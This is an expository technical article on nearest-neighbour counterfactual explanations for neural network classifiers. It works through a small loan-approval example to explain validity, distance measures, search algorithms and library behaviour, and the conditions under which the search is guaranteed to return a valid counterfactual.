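# Nearest-neighbour counterfactual explanations for neural network classifiers: how they are found and when they are guaranteed valid

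## What is a counterfactual explanation, and when is it valid?

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision is an altered version of the input for which the decision would have gone the other way. For example, if a bank's software turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year, a counterfactual explanation might tell her that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000 and everything else had been the same. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives this example and proposes such statements as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect, in the context of the European Union's data protection law.

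They intended these explanations to help people understand the decision, contest it, and find out what to change before applying again. They argued that none of these uses requires looking inside the software, which is a large part of the idea's appeal. Even a small neural network that they trained to predict law students' grades from three features had 941 weights, too many for anyone to find the reason for a prediction by reading them.

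A program can construct the altered input by adjusting the applicant's figures until the decision flips. The nearest-neighbour method instead searches the classifier's training data and returns the example closest to the applicant among those the classifier assigns to the other class. Such examples are called "nearest unlike neighbours", a term that *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (Smyth and Keane, 2021) traces to work from 1994.

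### A network that decides on loans

A neural network classifier is a function that turns a list of numbers, called features, into a score. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. With two classes, the last step is usually the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a score between 0 and 1. A threshold, typically 0.5, then turns the score into a class. With more classes, there is usually one score for each, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Training sets the weights and biases, and the function then stays the same until someone retrains the network.

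Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, use a network small enough to work through by hand. It computes

σ(max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂)).

Suppose a lender uses this network, where x₁ is an income score and x₂ is a debt score, both non-negative. The lender approves an application if the output is at least 0.5. Since σ(0) = 0.5, it approves whenever x₁ ≥ x₂. For an applicant with scores (0.4, 0.7), the network outputs σ(−0.3), about 0.43, so the lender refuses. This applicant is the query, the input whose classification we want to explain.

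The lender also has four past applicants on file. It lent to all of them before it had the network, so it knows how each loan turned out.

| | Income score x₁ | Debt score x₂ | Network's score | Network's decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.43 | refuse | – |
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.48 | refuse | repaid |
| B | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.56 | approve | repaid |
| C | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.51 | approve | defaulted |
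| D | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 | approve | repaid |

The network is wrong about two of the four. It refuses A, who repaid, and approves C, who defaulted. Real classifiers make both kinds of mistake on their own training data, so it matters a lot whether a definition refers to the network's decision or to the recorded outcome.

### The standard definition

Jiang and colleagues give the definition that most of the literature shares. Take a network f, a query x, a target class (the class the counterfactual should receive, here approval) and a measure of distance d. A counterfactual explanation is then a solution x′ to the problem

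minimise d(x, x′) over all inputs x′, subject to f(x′) = the target class.

The constraint makes the answer a counterfactual, and the minimisation makes it useful. Without the minimisation, the answer could be that the network would have approved a millionaire with no debts, which is true but tells the refused applicant very little about her own case.

The wording comes from philosophy, where Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed an account around 1970 on which "if A had been so, C would have been so" is true when C holds in all the possible worlds closest to ours in which A holds. For a classifier, the worlds are inputs. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, apply this account literally and point out that several inputs can tie for closest. Their example is a classifier with three yes/no features that outputs 1 if the first two are both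 on, or if the third is on. It outputs 0 for the query (1, 0, 0), and switching on either the second or the third feature alone changes the output to 1. Each answer changes only one feature, so a faithful version of the philosophers' account has to report both. In general, this requires listing every input at the minimum distance, which takes a lot of computation and may be infeasible when there are infinitely many possible inputs. Most methods instead return one or a few points.

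Existing methods also tend not to solve the problem as stated. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, observe that most are heuristics, which usually find an input that meets the constraint but don't guarantee that it is the closest. So in practice people use the word "counterfactual" more loosely than the definition allows, for any input offered as an explanation because it resembles the query and is meant to be classified as the target class, whether or not it is.

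### Validity

A counterfactual is valid if the network assigns it to the target class. Running the network on it once is enough to check this.

With more than two classes there is a small ambiguity. Smyth and Keane distinguish a lenient test, which any class other than the query's will pass, from a strict one, which only one particular class will pass. Fixing the target class in advance amounts to the strict test. (For the lender, with two classes, there is no difference.)

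Validity in this sense is a property of a single counterfactual. Papers that compare methods also use the word for a rate. *FlowCF* (2026), which presents a generator of counterfactuals for tabular data, reports the share of explained inputs whose counterfactual flips the classifier's prediction. That rate should be read alongside coverage, the share of queries for which a method returns a valid counterfactual. If a method returns counterfactuals for only half of the queries and all of them are valid, its validity rate is 100% but its coverage is 50%. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, treat full coverage as a practical requirement. United States law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, so they cannot rely on a method that fails on some refusals.

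The validity of a counterfactual concerns only the classifier's decision at one point. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She works out that she can save the money in two years. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would be at least as good, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. She may also assume that similar applicants would get similar advice. Validity supports none of these assumptions, because a complicated classifier can approve one point while refusing others right next to it.

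Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish weak from strong validity. A change is weakly valid, which is the ordinary sense of "valid", if it flips the decision for the query with all other features held fixed. It is strongly valid if it flips the decision whatever values the other features take. Raising the refused applicant's income score to 0.75 is weakly valid because the network would then approve her at her debt score of 0.7. It is not strongly valid because the network would refuse someone with the same income score and a debt score of 0.9. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can guarantee strong validity while always returning an answer and building it only from values that differ from the query's.

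Validity also leaves open what would happen in the world. Wachter and colleagues noted that a counterfactual describes what the system believes, which "need not reflect reality". König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital that uses a classifier to predict from symptoms and other data which visitors have Covid, and admits those at low risk. A visitor who takes cough drops may change the prediction, but not whether she is infected. König and colleagues call getting the desired prediction acceptance and changing the real condition improvement. Validity concerns only acceptance. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) still finds that methods for advising people on how to overturn a decision typically aim only to change the prediction. In the lending example, someone who reaches C's scores of (0.6,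 0.55) will get the loan but may fail to repay it, as C did.

This is a serious limitation for some purposes. It matters less if the aim is to find out how the network decides, because then the network's decision is what needs explaining, even when it is mistaken.

### Distance and the other desired properties

Distance is how far the counterfactual lies from the query under a stated measure. Many papers call it "cost", on the assumption that larger changes take more effort to make, though a formula over features approximates effort only roughly at best.

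The choice of distance formula can considerably change the counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues used a grade-predicting network to find what would have given an average predicted result to a student with a grade-point average of 3.1 and an entrance exam score of 39. When they measured distance as the sum of squared differences between the raw numbers, the answer was a grade-point average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. Exam scores have a much wider range than grade-point averages, so a large drop in the student's grade-point average added little to the distance. When they scaled each feature by its standard deviation, the answer became 3.0 and 34.0. The measure they recommend adds up the absolute differences, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (the median distance of its values from their own median). Sums of absolute differences also tend to favour counterfactuals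 that leave most features unchanged.

That last tendency matters because of sparsity, the number of features that differ between the query and the counterfactual. People can keep only a limited number of changes in mind, and Smyth and Keane set the limit at two. Sparsity doesn't measure how large each change is, so, as Brughmans and colleagues note, a $200 raise and a $10,000 raise are equally sparse.

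Plausibility is how well the counterfactual fits the distribution the data come from. Brughmans and colleagues use advice to wait until the age of 140 for a loan as an example of an implausible counterfactual. Researchers cannot measure plausibility directly, so they use proxies such as the distance to the nearest few training examples, or the likelihood of the point under a statistical model of the data, as in *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (2024). Actionability is whether the person could make the changes. Nobody can change their country of birth, an example from the documentation of the R package *counterfactuals* (2023), and age can only increase. A counterfactual can therefore be plausible without being actionable, for example if it describes a 25-year-old borrower but the applicant is 40.

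Sparse counterfactuals are often close ones, but Brughmans and colleagues found a trade-off between plausibility and either sparsity or closeness. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) concludes that there are no clear guidelines for evaluating counterfactuals by any single measure, beyond checking that they are valid. This seems right, and it is a reason to treat validity differently from the other properties. An applicant can still learn something true about the network from a valid counterfactual that is somewhat distant or implausible, whereas an invalid one would lead her to believe that a change would have got her the loan when it would not have.

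### Two senses of "nearest"

"The nearest counterfactual" can mean two things, depending on where one looks.

One kind is the closest possible counterfactual, which is the valid input nearest to the query in the whole input space, even if no such person has ever existed. The standard definition describes this kind, which Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call a strong counterfactual in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. With two classes, if the strong counterfactual lies at distance r from the query, the network gives every input closer than r the same class as the query.

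Strictly speaking, a closest counterfactual may not exist. The lender approves at a score of exactly 0.5, so the boundary x₁ = x₂ belongs to the approved side, and a refused applicant has a closest approved point. An approved applicant has no closest refused point, because for any refused point there is another one closer to her. Günther and colleagues mention the problem and set it aside, since a tiny step over the boundary is good enough.

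The other sense is the nearest-neighbour counterfactual, which is the stored example closest to the query among those that the network assigns to the target class. For the lender, that means choosing from the people on file. Smyth and Keane call such examples "native" counterfactuals, as opposed to synthetic ones that a program generates. Because there are finitely many stored examples, a closest one always exists if the network assigns at least one of them to the target class, though several may tie. It can never be closer than the closest possible counterfactual, because every stored example is a point in the input space. It also gives less information about the inputs around the query. The network assigns every nearer stored example to a class other than the target, but nearer points that aren't stored could be in any class, including the target.

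Definitions of the nearest unlike neighbour also differ on what "unlike" means. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) takes the closest training point that receives a different prediction from the classifier. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) takes the closest one with a different label (the recorded outcome). The two definitions would always agree if the network classified all its training data correctly, but they disagree on the lender's files. A repaid, so the label-based definition allows A to explain a refusal. But the network refuses A too, so an applicant who changed their details to match A's would still be refused.

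## How is a counterfactual found among the training examples?

To avoid returning someone like A, the search first goes by the network's decisions and only then looks for the closest example. It has four steps:

1. Run the network on every stored example and note the class it assigns.
2. Keep the examples that the network assigns to the target class. These form the candidate set.
3. Compute the distance from the query to each candidate.
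4. Return the candidate with the smallest distance.

In their survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) write the search for a counterfactual as the standard minimisation problem, except that the inputs x′ must come from the training set.

In the lending example, the first two steps remove A and leave B, C and D. The third step needs a distance formula. One common choice is L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the features. The query has an income score of 0.4 and a debt score of 0.7, so the distances are:

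| Candidate | Difference in income score | Difference in debt score | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The search returns C, and the lender can tell the applicant that the network would have approved her with an income score of 0.6 and a debt score of 0.55. A is closer still, at 0.2, but never reached the third step. That C defaulted makes no difference here. (NICE, the method of Brughmans and colleagues, also requires the recorded outcome to match the prediction, which would rule out C and leave B as the answer.)

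The search uses only the network's outputs, so it works the same way for any other kind of classifier. If whoever runs it does not have access to the training data, they can search any other set of realistic inputs that the network can classify.

### Where the idea came from

The nearest unlike neighbour comes from work on nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a new case the class of the most similar stored case. Dasarathy (1995), in *Nearest unlike neighbor (NUN)*, used the concept to measure how confident such a classifier should be in a decision. A user could then set a threshold and reject decisions whose confidence fell below it. The concept was already a few years old by then and had been used in designing these classifiers.

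Researchers in case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by retrieving similar past ones, then took up the unlike neighbour, but they rarely showed it to users. According to Poché and colleagues, Doyle and colleagues used it only to find "even if" explanations, such as "you would have been refused even if you had earned £2,000 more". Cummins and Bridge showed it to users as the "nearest miss", alongside an "even if" explanation. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, also found few papers in the field that took unlike neighbours seriously as explanations.

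Keane and Smyth build on a method Keane had developed with Kenny, which uses a library of past cases to explain the predictions of an opaque model, such as a neural network. They imagine an app that predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. The app predicts that an 80 kg man who has drunk six units in an hour on an empty stomach is over the limit. A good counterfactual case would be a man with the same details who drank the same amount over an hour and a half and was under the limit.

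*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes an application built by Google researchers for inspecting trained models without writing much code. When a user selects an example, the tool can highlight the most similar example that the model classifies differently. Poché and colleagues seem to have overlooked this tool, because they wrote four years later that they knew of no use of unlike neighbours as explanations except the nearest miss.

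Wexler and colleagues demonstrate the feature on census data, with a network that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. They loaded 500 examples from the test set and selected a person with a capital gain of $3,411, whom the network placed in the lower income group. The nearest person in the higher group was slightly younger, worked more hours a week and had no capital gain. This was odd, because raising the selected person's capital gain to $20,000 also moved them into the higher group and increased the network's score from 0.336 to 0.991. When the researchers plotted the score against capital gains, they found that the network associated a small gain with low income, but not a gain of zero. The neighbour gave them a reason to check this, but couldn't have established it alone because it differed in other features too.

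The What-If Tool also handles models that predict a number instead of a class. For these models, according to the tool's *Find a Counterfactual* tutorial, an example counts as a counterfactual if its prediction differs from the selected example's by more than a threshold. The default threshold is the standard deviation of the predictions.

### Choosing a distance

The filter fixes who can be returned, but the distance formula picks the winner, and it's easy to get this wrong without noticing. Suppose an applicant earns £30,000 and has been in her job for 2 years, and the lender has two candidates on file. E earns £31,000 and has 12 years in the job. F earns £36,000 and has 3 years. These are the L1 distances:

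| Unit of income | Distance to E | Distance to F | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pounds | 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 | 6,000 + 1 = 6,001 | E |
| Thousands of pounds | 1 + 10 = 11 | 6 + 1 = 7 | F |

Nothing about the three people has changed between the rows. In pounds, income swamps everything else, and the years in the job barely count.

The usual remedy is to divide each feature's difference by a measure of how much that feature varies in the data, so the units cancel. Brughmans and colleagues divide by the range (the feature's highest value minus its lowest), Wexler and colleagues by the standard deviation, and Wachter and colleagues by the median absolute deviation.

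Scaling each feature by its range is simple but sensitive to outliers. Suppose incomes on file run from £20,000 to £40,000 and years in the job from 0 to 40. E's distance is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30 and F's is 0.30 + 0.025 = 0.325, so E is nearest. If the lender adds one person who earns £80,000, the range of incomes triples, E's distance becomes 0.27 and F's 0.125, and the search returns F. This happens even if the network classifies the high earner as a refusal, which rules that person out as a candidate.

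A single outlier hardly affects the median absolute deviation, but the formula divides by this measure, which can be zero. In the census data, about 90% of people have a capital gain of zero, so the median and the median distance from it are both zero. Software that uses this measure needs a fallback for such features.

#### L1 or L2

The main alternative to L1 is L2 (Euclidean) distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Squaring makes one large difference count for more than several small ones with the same total. Suppose one candidate differs from the query by 0.5 in a single feature and another differs by 0.3 in each of two features. Their L1 distances are 0.5 and 0.6, but their L2 distances are 0.5 and about 0.42. The first candidate, which is sparser, is nearer under L1, and the second is nearer under L2.

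The choice of formula makes no difference for the lender's original files. C is closer to the query than B and D in both features, so it is the nearest of the three under either formula, however the features are rescaled. The What-If Tool uses L1 by default because Wexler and colleagues considered it more intuitive for non-experts. They added L2 because early users asked for it.

#### Mixing numbers and categories

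Many tables also contain categories, such as occupation or type of housing, and subtracting a tenant from a homeowner makes no sense. Brughmans and colleagues use a measure that treats the two kinds of feature separately. For values a and b of one feature, the distance is

- 0 if the feature is categorical and a = b,
- 1 if the feature is categorical and a ≠ b,
- |a − b| / range if the feature is numerical.

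The total distance is the sum over all features. Suppose the applicant above rents her home, as F does, while E owns one. With the wider range of incomes, F's distance stays at 0.125 and E's rises from 0.27 to 1.27. A different type of housing counts as much as the full gap between the lowest and highest income on file, so examples in the same categories as the query are much more likely to be its nearest neighbours.

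Brughmans and colleagues say that each feature contributes between 0 and 1, but this is guaranteed only if the query lies within the range of the stored data. The four debt scores on file run from 0.2 to 0.6. The refused applicant's score is 0.7, and her difference from D in that feature is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25.

When two examples differ in a categorical feature, the What-If Tool instead sets the distance for that feature to the probability that two random examples from the dataset have the same value. If half of the people rent and half own, a mismatch in housing counts for 0.5. If people are spread evenly over 20 occupations, a mismatch in occupation counts for only 0.05. The tool measures numerical differences in standard deviations, and these are often greater than 1. Numerical features therefore matter far more in this tool than in NICE, and the two could return different people from the same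 dataset even if they applied the same filter.

#### Whose idea of similarity?

None of these formulas depends on what the network has learned. Even if the network ignores a feature, a difference in that feature still increases a candidate's distance. Poché and colleagues describe several ways to make the distance depend on the network. One weights each feature by its importance to the trained network, with the same weights for every example. Another, by Kenny and Keane, computes how much each feature contributed to the network's output for each example, then looks for neighbours with similar contributions. Others measure distance in the network's internal representation, an option that matters most for images.

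Poché and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether any of these is best, and they note doubts about whether such importance scores reflect what happens inside a network. For tabular data, there is also a practical reason to keep the plain features. If the distance is supposed to show how much an applicant would have to change, it should measure differences in her circumstances rather than in the network's internals.

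Wachter and colleagues thought that the right distance measure depends on the case, including what the person can change. A search over stored examples can partly account for this by removing candidates instead of adjusting the formula. *WhatIf for Classification Tasks*, a version of the search for the R programming language, lets the user set lower and upper limits on features and ignores any example outside them. For instance, setting the lower limit for age to the applicant's present age removes everyone younger than she is.

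### How much computation it takes

Comparing the query with every candidate takes about n × m subtractions for n candidates and m features. For 100,000 candidates and 50 features, that is five million subtractions, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Poché and colleagues say that computing the distance to every training example is prohibitive for large datasets. This may be true for millions of images, but most loan-applicant datasets are far smaller.

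*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* reports that the running time of nearest-neighbour methods grows with the square of the number of features, which is less favourable than n × m. In the analysis by Brughmans and colleagues, the squared term comes from a later stage of NICE that copies features from the neighbour into the query. Finding the neighbour takes time proportional to the number of features.

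The first step, running the network, often takes longer than measuring the distances. A network with 10,000 weights needs roughly 10,000 multiplications per example, while measuring the example's distance from the query takes 50 subtractions. But the network's decisions about the stored examples don't depend on the query, so a program can compute them once, save the candidate set for each class, and use it for every later query. It has to repeat this work only when someone retrains the network. If someone adds an example, the network has to classify only that one.

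#### k-d trees

A program can avoid measuring the distance to every candidate by sorting the candidates into a k-d tree. It splits them in half by the value of one feature, splits each half again by some feature, and continues until each group is small. To answer a query, it goes down the tree to the group where the query would belong and finds the nearest candidate there. Then it works back up the tree, skipping any part too far from the query to contain a closer candidate.

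Suppose the lender's tree splits the three candidates at an income score of 0.75, with C on one side and B and D on the other. The query's income score is 0.4, so the search starts on C's side and finds C at a distance of 0.35. Every candidate on the other side has an income score of at least 0.75, so it is at least 0.35 away from the query on income alone. None of them can be closer than C, so the program never computes the distances to B and D.

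For three candidates this saves little, but the saving grows quickly with more candidates. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, a tree for n candidates has 1 + log₂((n − 1)/s) levels, where the logarithm is rounded down and s is the minimum group size, according to a comment in GitVerse's copy of *binary tree.pxi*. With groups of at least 40, a tree for 100,000 candidates has 12 levels and a tree for a million has 15. With only a few features, the time per query grows about as slowly as the number of levels.

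The tree loses its advantage when there are many features. Each split limits only one feature, and splitting once on each of 20 features would take 2²⁰ groups, or about a million. Real trees are much shallower, so a typical part of the tree restricts only a few features. The program can skip a part only if everything in it must be farther away than the best candidate so far. It can count only the few restricted features when it checks this, while the distance to the best candidate is a sum over all features. As a result, it skips very little and may take longer than a plain scan. Categorical features make this worse, because programs usually turn each one into several yes/no columns.

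That conversion at least makes NICE's measure usable with a k-d tree. If each numerical column is divided by its range and each yes/no column uses the values 0 and ½, two different categories differ by ½ in two columns, for a total of 1. Ordinary L1 distance on the converted table then equals the mixed measure.

#### Approximate search

For data with very many features, programs often use a search that will probably, but not certainly, find the nearest neighbour. Captum, a library for interpreting neural networks, can use the Annoy package for this. Annoy builds several trees that tend to group nearby examples together. The search may miss the nearest example, but building more trees makes that less likely.

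For counterfactuals, this kind of error is fairly harmless as long as the trees contain only candidates. The search still returns an example that the network assigns to the target class, though perhaps not the nearest one. If a program instead searches the whole dataset and filters the results afterwards, all of the neighbours it retrieves may belong to the query's own class, in which case it finds no counterfactual.

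### What current libraries do

RobustX is a Python library for comparing methods of generating counterfactuals. It has two versions of the basic search, called NNCE and KDTreeNNCE.

The RobustX code for NNCE follows the four steps closely. It runs the model on all the training inputs and assigns each a class from the model's output, with 0.5 as the threshold, ignoring the recorded outcomes. Then it goes through the rows one by one, skips those not assigned the target class, and keeps the closest so far. If two rows are equally close, it keeps the one that comes first in the file. The default distance is Euclidean, and NNCE does no scaling of its own, so incomes in pounds will cause the problem with E and F unless users scale the data beforehand or supply their own distance function.

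KDTreeNNCE replaces the row-by-row scan in RobustX with a k-d tree. The library reuses this search at the start of another method, DiverseRobustCE, where it applies the same filter, builds a tree from the candidates alone and finds the nearest one. The search reruns the model and rebuilds the tree on every call, which is wasteful for a single query because building a tree takes more work than one scan. A third method, RNCE, saves its candidate set between queries, but RobustX still builds a new tree for each. This extra work matters little on small datasets. In the library's own example, KDTreeNNCE takes about 0.2 seconds to explain every unfavourable prediction on the Ionosphere dataset, which has 351 examples and 34 features.

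DiverseRobustCE returns the query itself if the network assigns no stored example to the target class, and RNCE does the same if its candidate set is empty. A program that doesn't check for this would present a refused loan applicant's unchanged application as one that would have been approved.

The humancompatible.explain library instead runs the model once, when the user sets up the method, and keeps the candidates for later. It converts categorical features into yes/no columns but leaves numbers as they are, and uses Euclidean distance. A mismatch in one categorical feature adds 2 to the squared distance, while a difference of £10 in income adds 100, so categorical features have almost no influence unless the user rescales income first.

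Xplique's *Naive CounterFactuals* describes the nearest unlike neighbour as the closest training example with a different label, but its filter compares the model's predictions. The R version uses Gower's dissimilarity by default, which averages the same quantities that NICE adds up and so ranks complete records in the same order. It also lets the user choose the interval in which an example's predicted probability for the target class must lie. For example, a lender could require an approval score of at least 0.55, which would exclude C, at 0.51, and return B.

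## Why is the result guaranteed to be valid, and on what conditions?

The search can't return an applicant whom the network rejects, because it removes all such applicants before it measures any distances. That is nearly the whole proof, but some of its assumptions are easy to break without noticing.

Let f be the network, x the query and t the target class, which differs from f(x). Let S be the stored examples, of which there are finitely many. The candidate set is

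C = {s in S : f(s) = t}.

If C is empty, the search reports that it found nothing. Otherwise it returns a member of C at the smallest distance from x.

The search is sound, meaning that everything it returns is valid, because it returns only members of C and f(s) = t for every s in C. It is also complete, meaning that it returns something whenever C has a member, because the distances from x to the members of C form a finite list, which has a smallest entry.

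The proof makes no assumptions about the network's weights, layers, gradients or accuracy, and it doesn't require a sensible distance formula. With a bad formula, the search may return someone irrelevant, but the network will still approve that person.

Jiang and colleagues prove the same two properties for a more demanding search, which accepts only examples that keep their class when the network's parameters change slightly. If no changes are allowed, their method reduces to the plain search. Amgoud and Cooper treat the two properties as axioms for explanation methods in general. Their "success" axiom requires at least one explanation for every query, and their "weak validity" axiom corresponds to soundness.

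Soundness and coverage are each easy to get alone. Any method can become sound by running the network on its own output and withholding whatever fails, though its coverage then drops. Any method can also return something every time if it is allowed to return invalid results. Some RobustX methods do this by returning the unchanged query when they find no candidate, so they are not sound in that case. The nearest-neighbour search provides both properties, but it must run the network once on each stored example.

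In *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019), Karimi, Barthe and colleagues use the search as a baseline called "Minimum Observable" and say it has 100% coverage "by definition". This is true as long as C isn't empty.

### Prediction or recorded outcome?

The proof needs f(s) = t, so the filter has to use the network's own decision. The lender's four past applicants show what happens with other filters:

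| Whom the filter keeps | Candidates | Returned | L1 distance | Network's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who repaid | A, B, D | A | 0.20 | refuse |
| Those the network approves | B, C, D | C | 0.35 | approve |
| Those who repaid and whom the network approves | B, D | B | 0.55 | approve |

A filter on recorded outcomes, or labels, returns A, who isn't a valid counterfactual.

The two filters differ only on examples that the network misclassifies, but there can be many of these. The neural network that Karimi and colleagues trained on the Adult census data misclassified 17.5% of its own training examples. The rate is probably higher among the examples that a search would return, because the nearest example with the other label tends to lie close to the boundary between the classes, where networks make most of their mistakes. In the lender's file, the two misclassified people are the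 two whose scores are closest to 0.5.

Most published definitions of the method use the prediction. Karimi and colleagues, for example, describe a search for the closest sample with a different prediction. The exception is *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, which uses the label and says that this guarantees a "realistic and interpretable instance". That is true of A, who is a real person, but it doesn't guarantee validity.

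In the paper's own experiments, a training example's label can differ from the class the classifier assigns it. On ten tabular datasets, the classifier gives each input the most common class among its seven nearest training examples. A training example is one of its own seven neighbours, so the other six can outvote its label. For images of handwritten digits, the researchers trained a network on only 2,000 of the 60,000 available images because they didn't want it to perform too well. A weaker network misclassifies more examples, so the choice of filter matters more.

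The paper also recommends counterfactuals mainly for queries in regions where the classes are mixed, because the nearest example with another label tends to be closer there. With one of its measures of mixing, the correlation with distance ranges from −0.45 to −0.89 across the ten datasets. But no classifier can get most labels right where the classes overlap heavily. So a label filter is most likely to return an invalid counterfactual in exactly the regions where the paper recommends using one. The paper judges counterfactuals by their distance from the query, and this would not reveal the problem. (A is the closest of the lender's four.)

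A paper's wording does not reliably show which filter its method uses, because "label" can also mean the class that the network predicts. Jiang and colleagues state their completeness result for stored examples "whose label differs" from the query's, but their algorithm tests the network's output. Checking the formula or the code is safer.

#### Requiring both

NICE also requires the label to match the prediction because, according to Brughmans and colleagues, a correctly classified example comes from a part of the input space where the network's predictions are "arguably more justified". They also expect such an example to be more likely to stay valid if another model replaces the network.

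This extra requirement can't harm soundness, because the network still approves everyone left in C. The same is true of any other rule that only removes candidates.

NICE's filter is not complete, because it can return nothing even when the data contain a valid counterfactual. If the lender has only A and C on file, the prediction filter returns C, but NICE's filter returns nobody, because A fails on the prediction and C fails on the label. Brughmans and colleagues promise 100% coverage, but this depends on having at least one correctly classified example in the target class. With thousands of examples and a reasonable network, there will nearly always be one.

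The requirement also limits which data the lender can use, because the lender can't apply NICE's filter to people whose outcome it doesn't know, such as recent borrowers who are still repaying. The plain search needs no labels, so the lender could include them.

### An empty candidate set

The network must assign the target class to at least one stored example. Assigning it to other possible inputs is not enough. If the lender had only A on file, the search would find nothing, even though the network would approve an applicant with scores of (0.7, 0.7).

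Amgoud and Cooper define a classifier as a function that assigns every class to at least one possible input. This ensures that a counterfactual exists among the possible inputs, but not that a given set of stored examples contains one. One of their examples is a classifier that chooses an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. It chooses the mountains for only two of the nine possible combinations: a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, and a freezing day with one who likes skiing. A search of only the other seven would not find a counterfactual that leads to the mountains.

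For rare classes, the chance of this is easy to estimate. Suppose the network assigns the target class to a share p of the population, and the n stored examples are a random sample from it. Then the probability that C is empty is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a thousand, this is about 37% with 1,000 stored examples and 0.7% with 5,000. (The formula is only approximate for training data, because the network has adapted to those examples.)

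Here p is the share that the network predicts, which may be far smaller than the true share. If one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, a network that never predicts fraud is right 99.9% of the time. With such a network, an auditor who asks what would have made a transaction count as fraud will get no answer, however many confirmed frauds are on file. This is the correct result, at least for those files, because the network classifies even the confirmed frauds as legitimate. A label filter would wrongly return one of them.

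The condition gets harder to meet as the number of classes grows. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* describes a method for detecting inputs unlike the training data by averaging the distances from an input to one counterfactual for every class except its own. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, this takes 99 searches per input. With a nearest-neighbour search, the average would be undefined if the network never predicted even one of those 99 classes for the stored images.

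Completeness also does not guarantee that the answer is useful. If C has only one member, the search returns that member for every query, however far away it is.

### The same network, and the same inputs

The same f must both filter the examples and decide about the applicant, and f includes everything between the raw application and the decision.

Retraining the network while keeping the old candidate set breaks the condition. Changing the preprocessing also breaks it, though less obviously. Suppose the software computes income scores by dividing each income by £50,000, so C, who earns £30,000, has a score of 0.6. The lender then raises the divisor to £60,000 to allow for higher earners. C's income score falls to 0.5, which is below C's debt score of 0.55, so the network now refuses C even though neither C nor the network's weights have changed.

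The threshold is part of f too. Suppose the lender approves only scores of at least 0.6, while the library that produces the explanations uses a threshold of 0.5. The library returns C, who scores 0.51, but the lender would refuse C. Of the people on file, only D, who scores 0.67, would get the loan.

The network must also give the same answer every time it is run on the same input. Some networks don't if the programmer leaves them in training mode. Dropout, for example, switches off random parts of the network during training, so if it is still on, C might pass the filter on one run and fail it on the next.

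Finally, the person must see the same example that the network classified. If the software rounds C's income or changes C's details to hide C's identity, the result is a new input that the network hasn't classified. The search by Jiang and colleagues has an optional last stage that moves the neighbour closer to the query. The result is still valid because the search tests every new point before accepting it.

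Running the deployed system once more on exactly what the applicant will see guards against all of these mistakes and takes little compute. If the result isn't the target class, some part of the process is inconsistent with the rest. This check restores soundness but not completeness, because the outdated filter may have excluded people whom the current system approves.

### Rules about who may be returned

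Lenders will often want to exclude some candidates, for example because the applicant could never become like them. Like NICE's extra requirement, this preserves soundness but may not preserve completeness.

Suppose the refused applicant can't raise her income score above 0.7. This removes B and D, and the search returns C. Suppose instead that the lender, for a safety margin, accepts only candidates with a network score of at least 0.55. This removes C, and the search returns B. Both rules are reasonable, but applying them together leaves no candidate for the search to return.

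Some inputs still satisfy both rules. For example, at (0.7, 0.4), the network's score is σ(0.3), about 0.57. But nobody on file has those input values, so the search can't return them. With rules, the search is guaranteed to return someone who is in the target class and satisfies every rule if such a person is on file.

#### Features that must stay the same

Rules that require a feature to stay exactly the same eliminate the most candidates. Suppose there are 10,000 candidates and one in 50 is the applicant's age, which leaves 200. If half of those share her sex, 100 remain. If a fifth of those share her marital status, 20 remain, and if a tenth of those share her occupation, two remain.

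Karimi and colleagues measured the effect of such a rule on the Adult data. For 500 people whom a random forest had placed in the unfavourable class, they found the nearest example in the other class, using a form of L1 distance. This neighbour was a different age in 92% of cases and younger in 34.6%. They then repeated the search for the affected people with a restriction on age. The new counterfactual was on average about 3.5 times as far away as the old one when age could not change, and about 1.9 times as far when age could not decrease.

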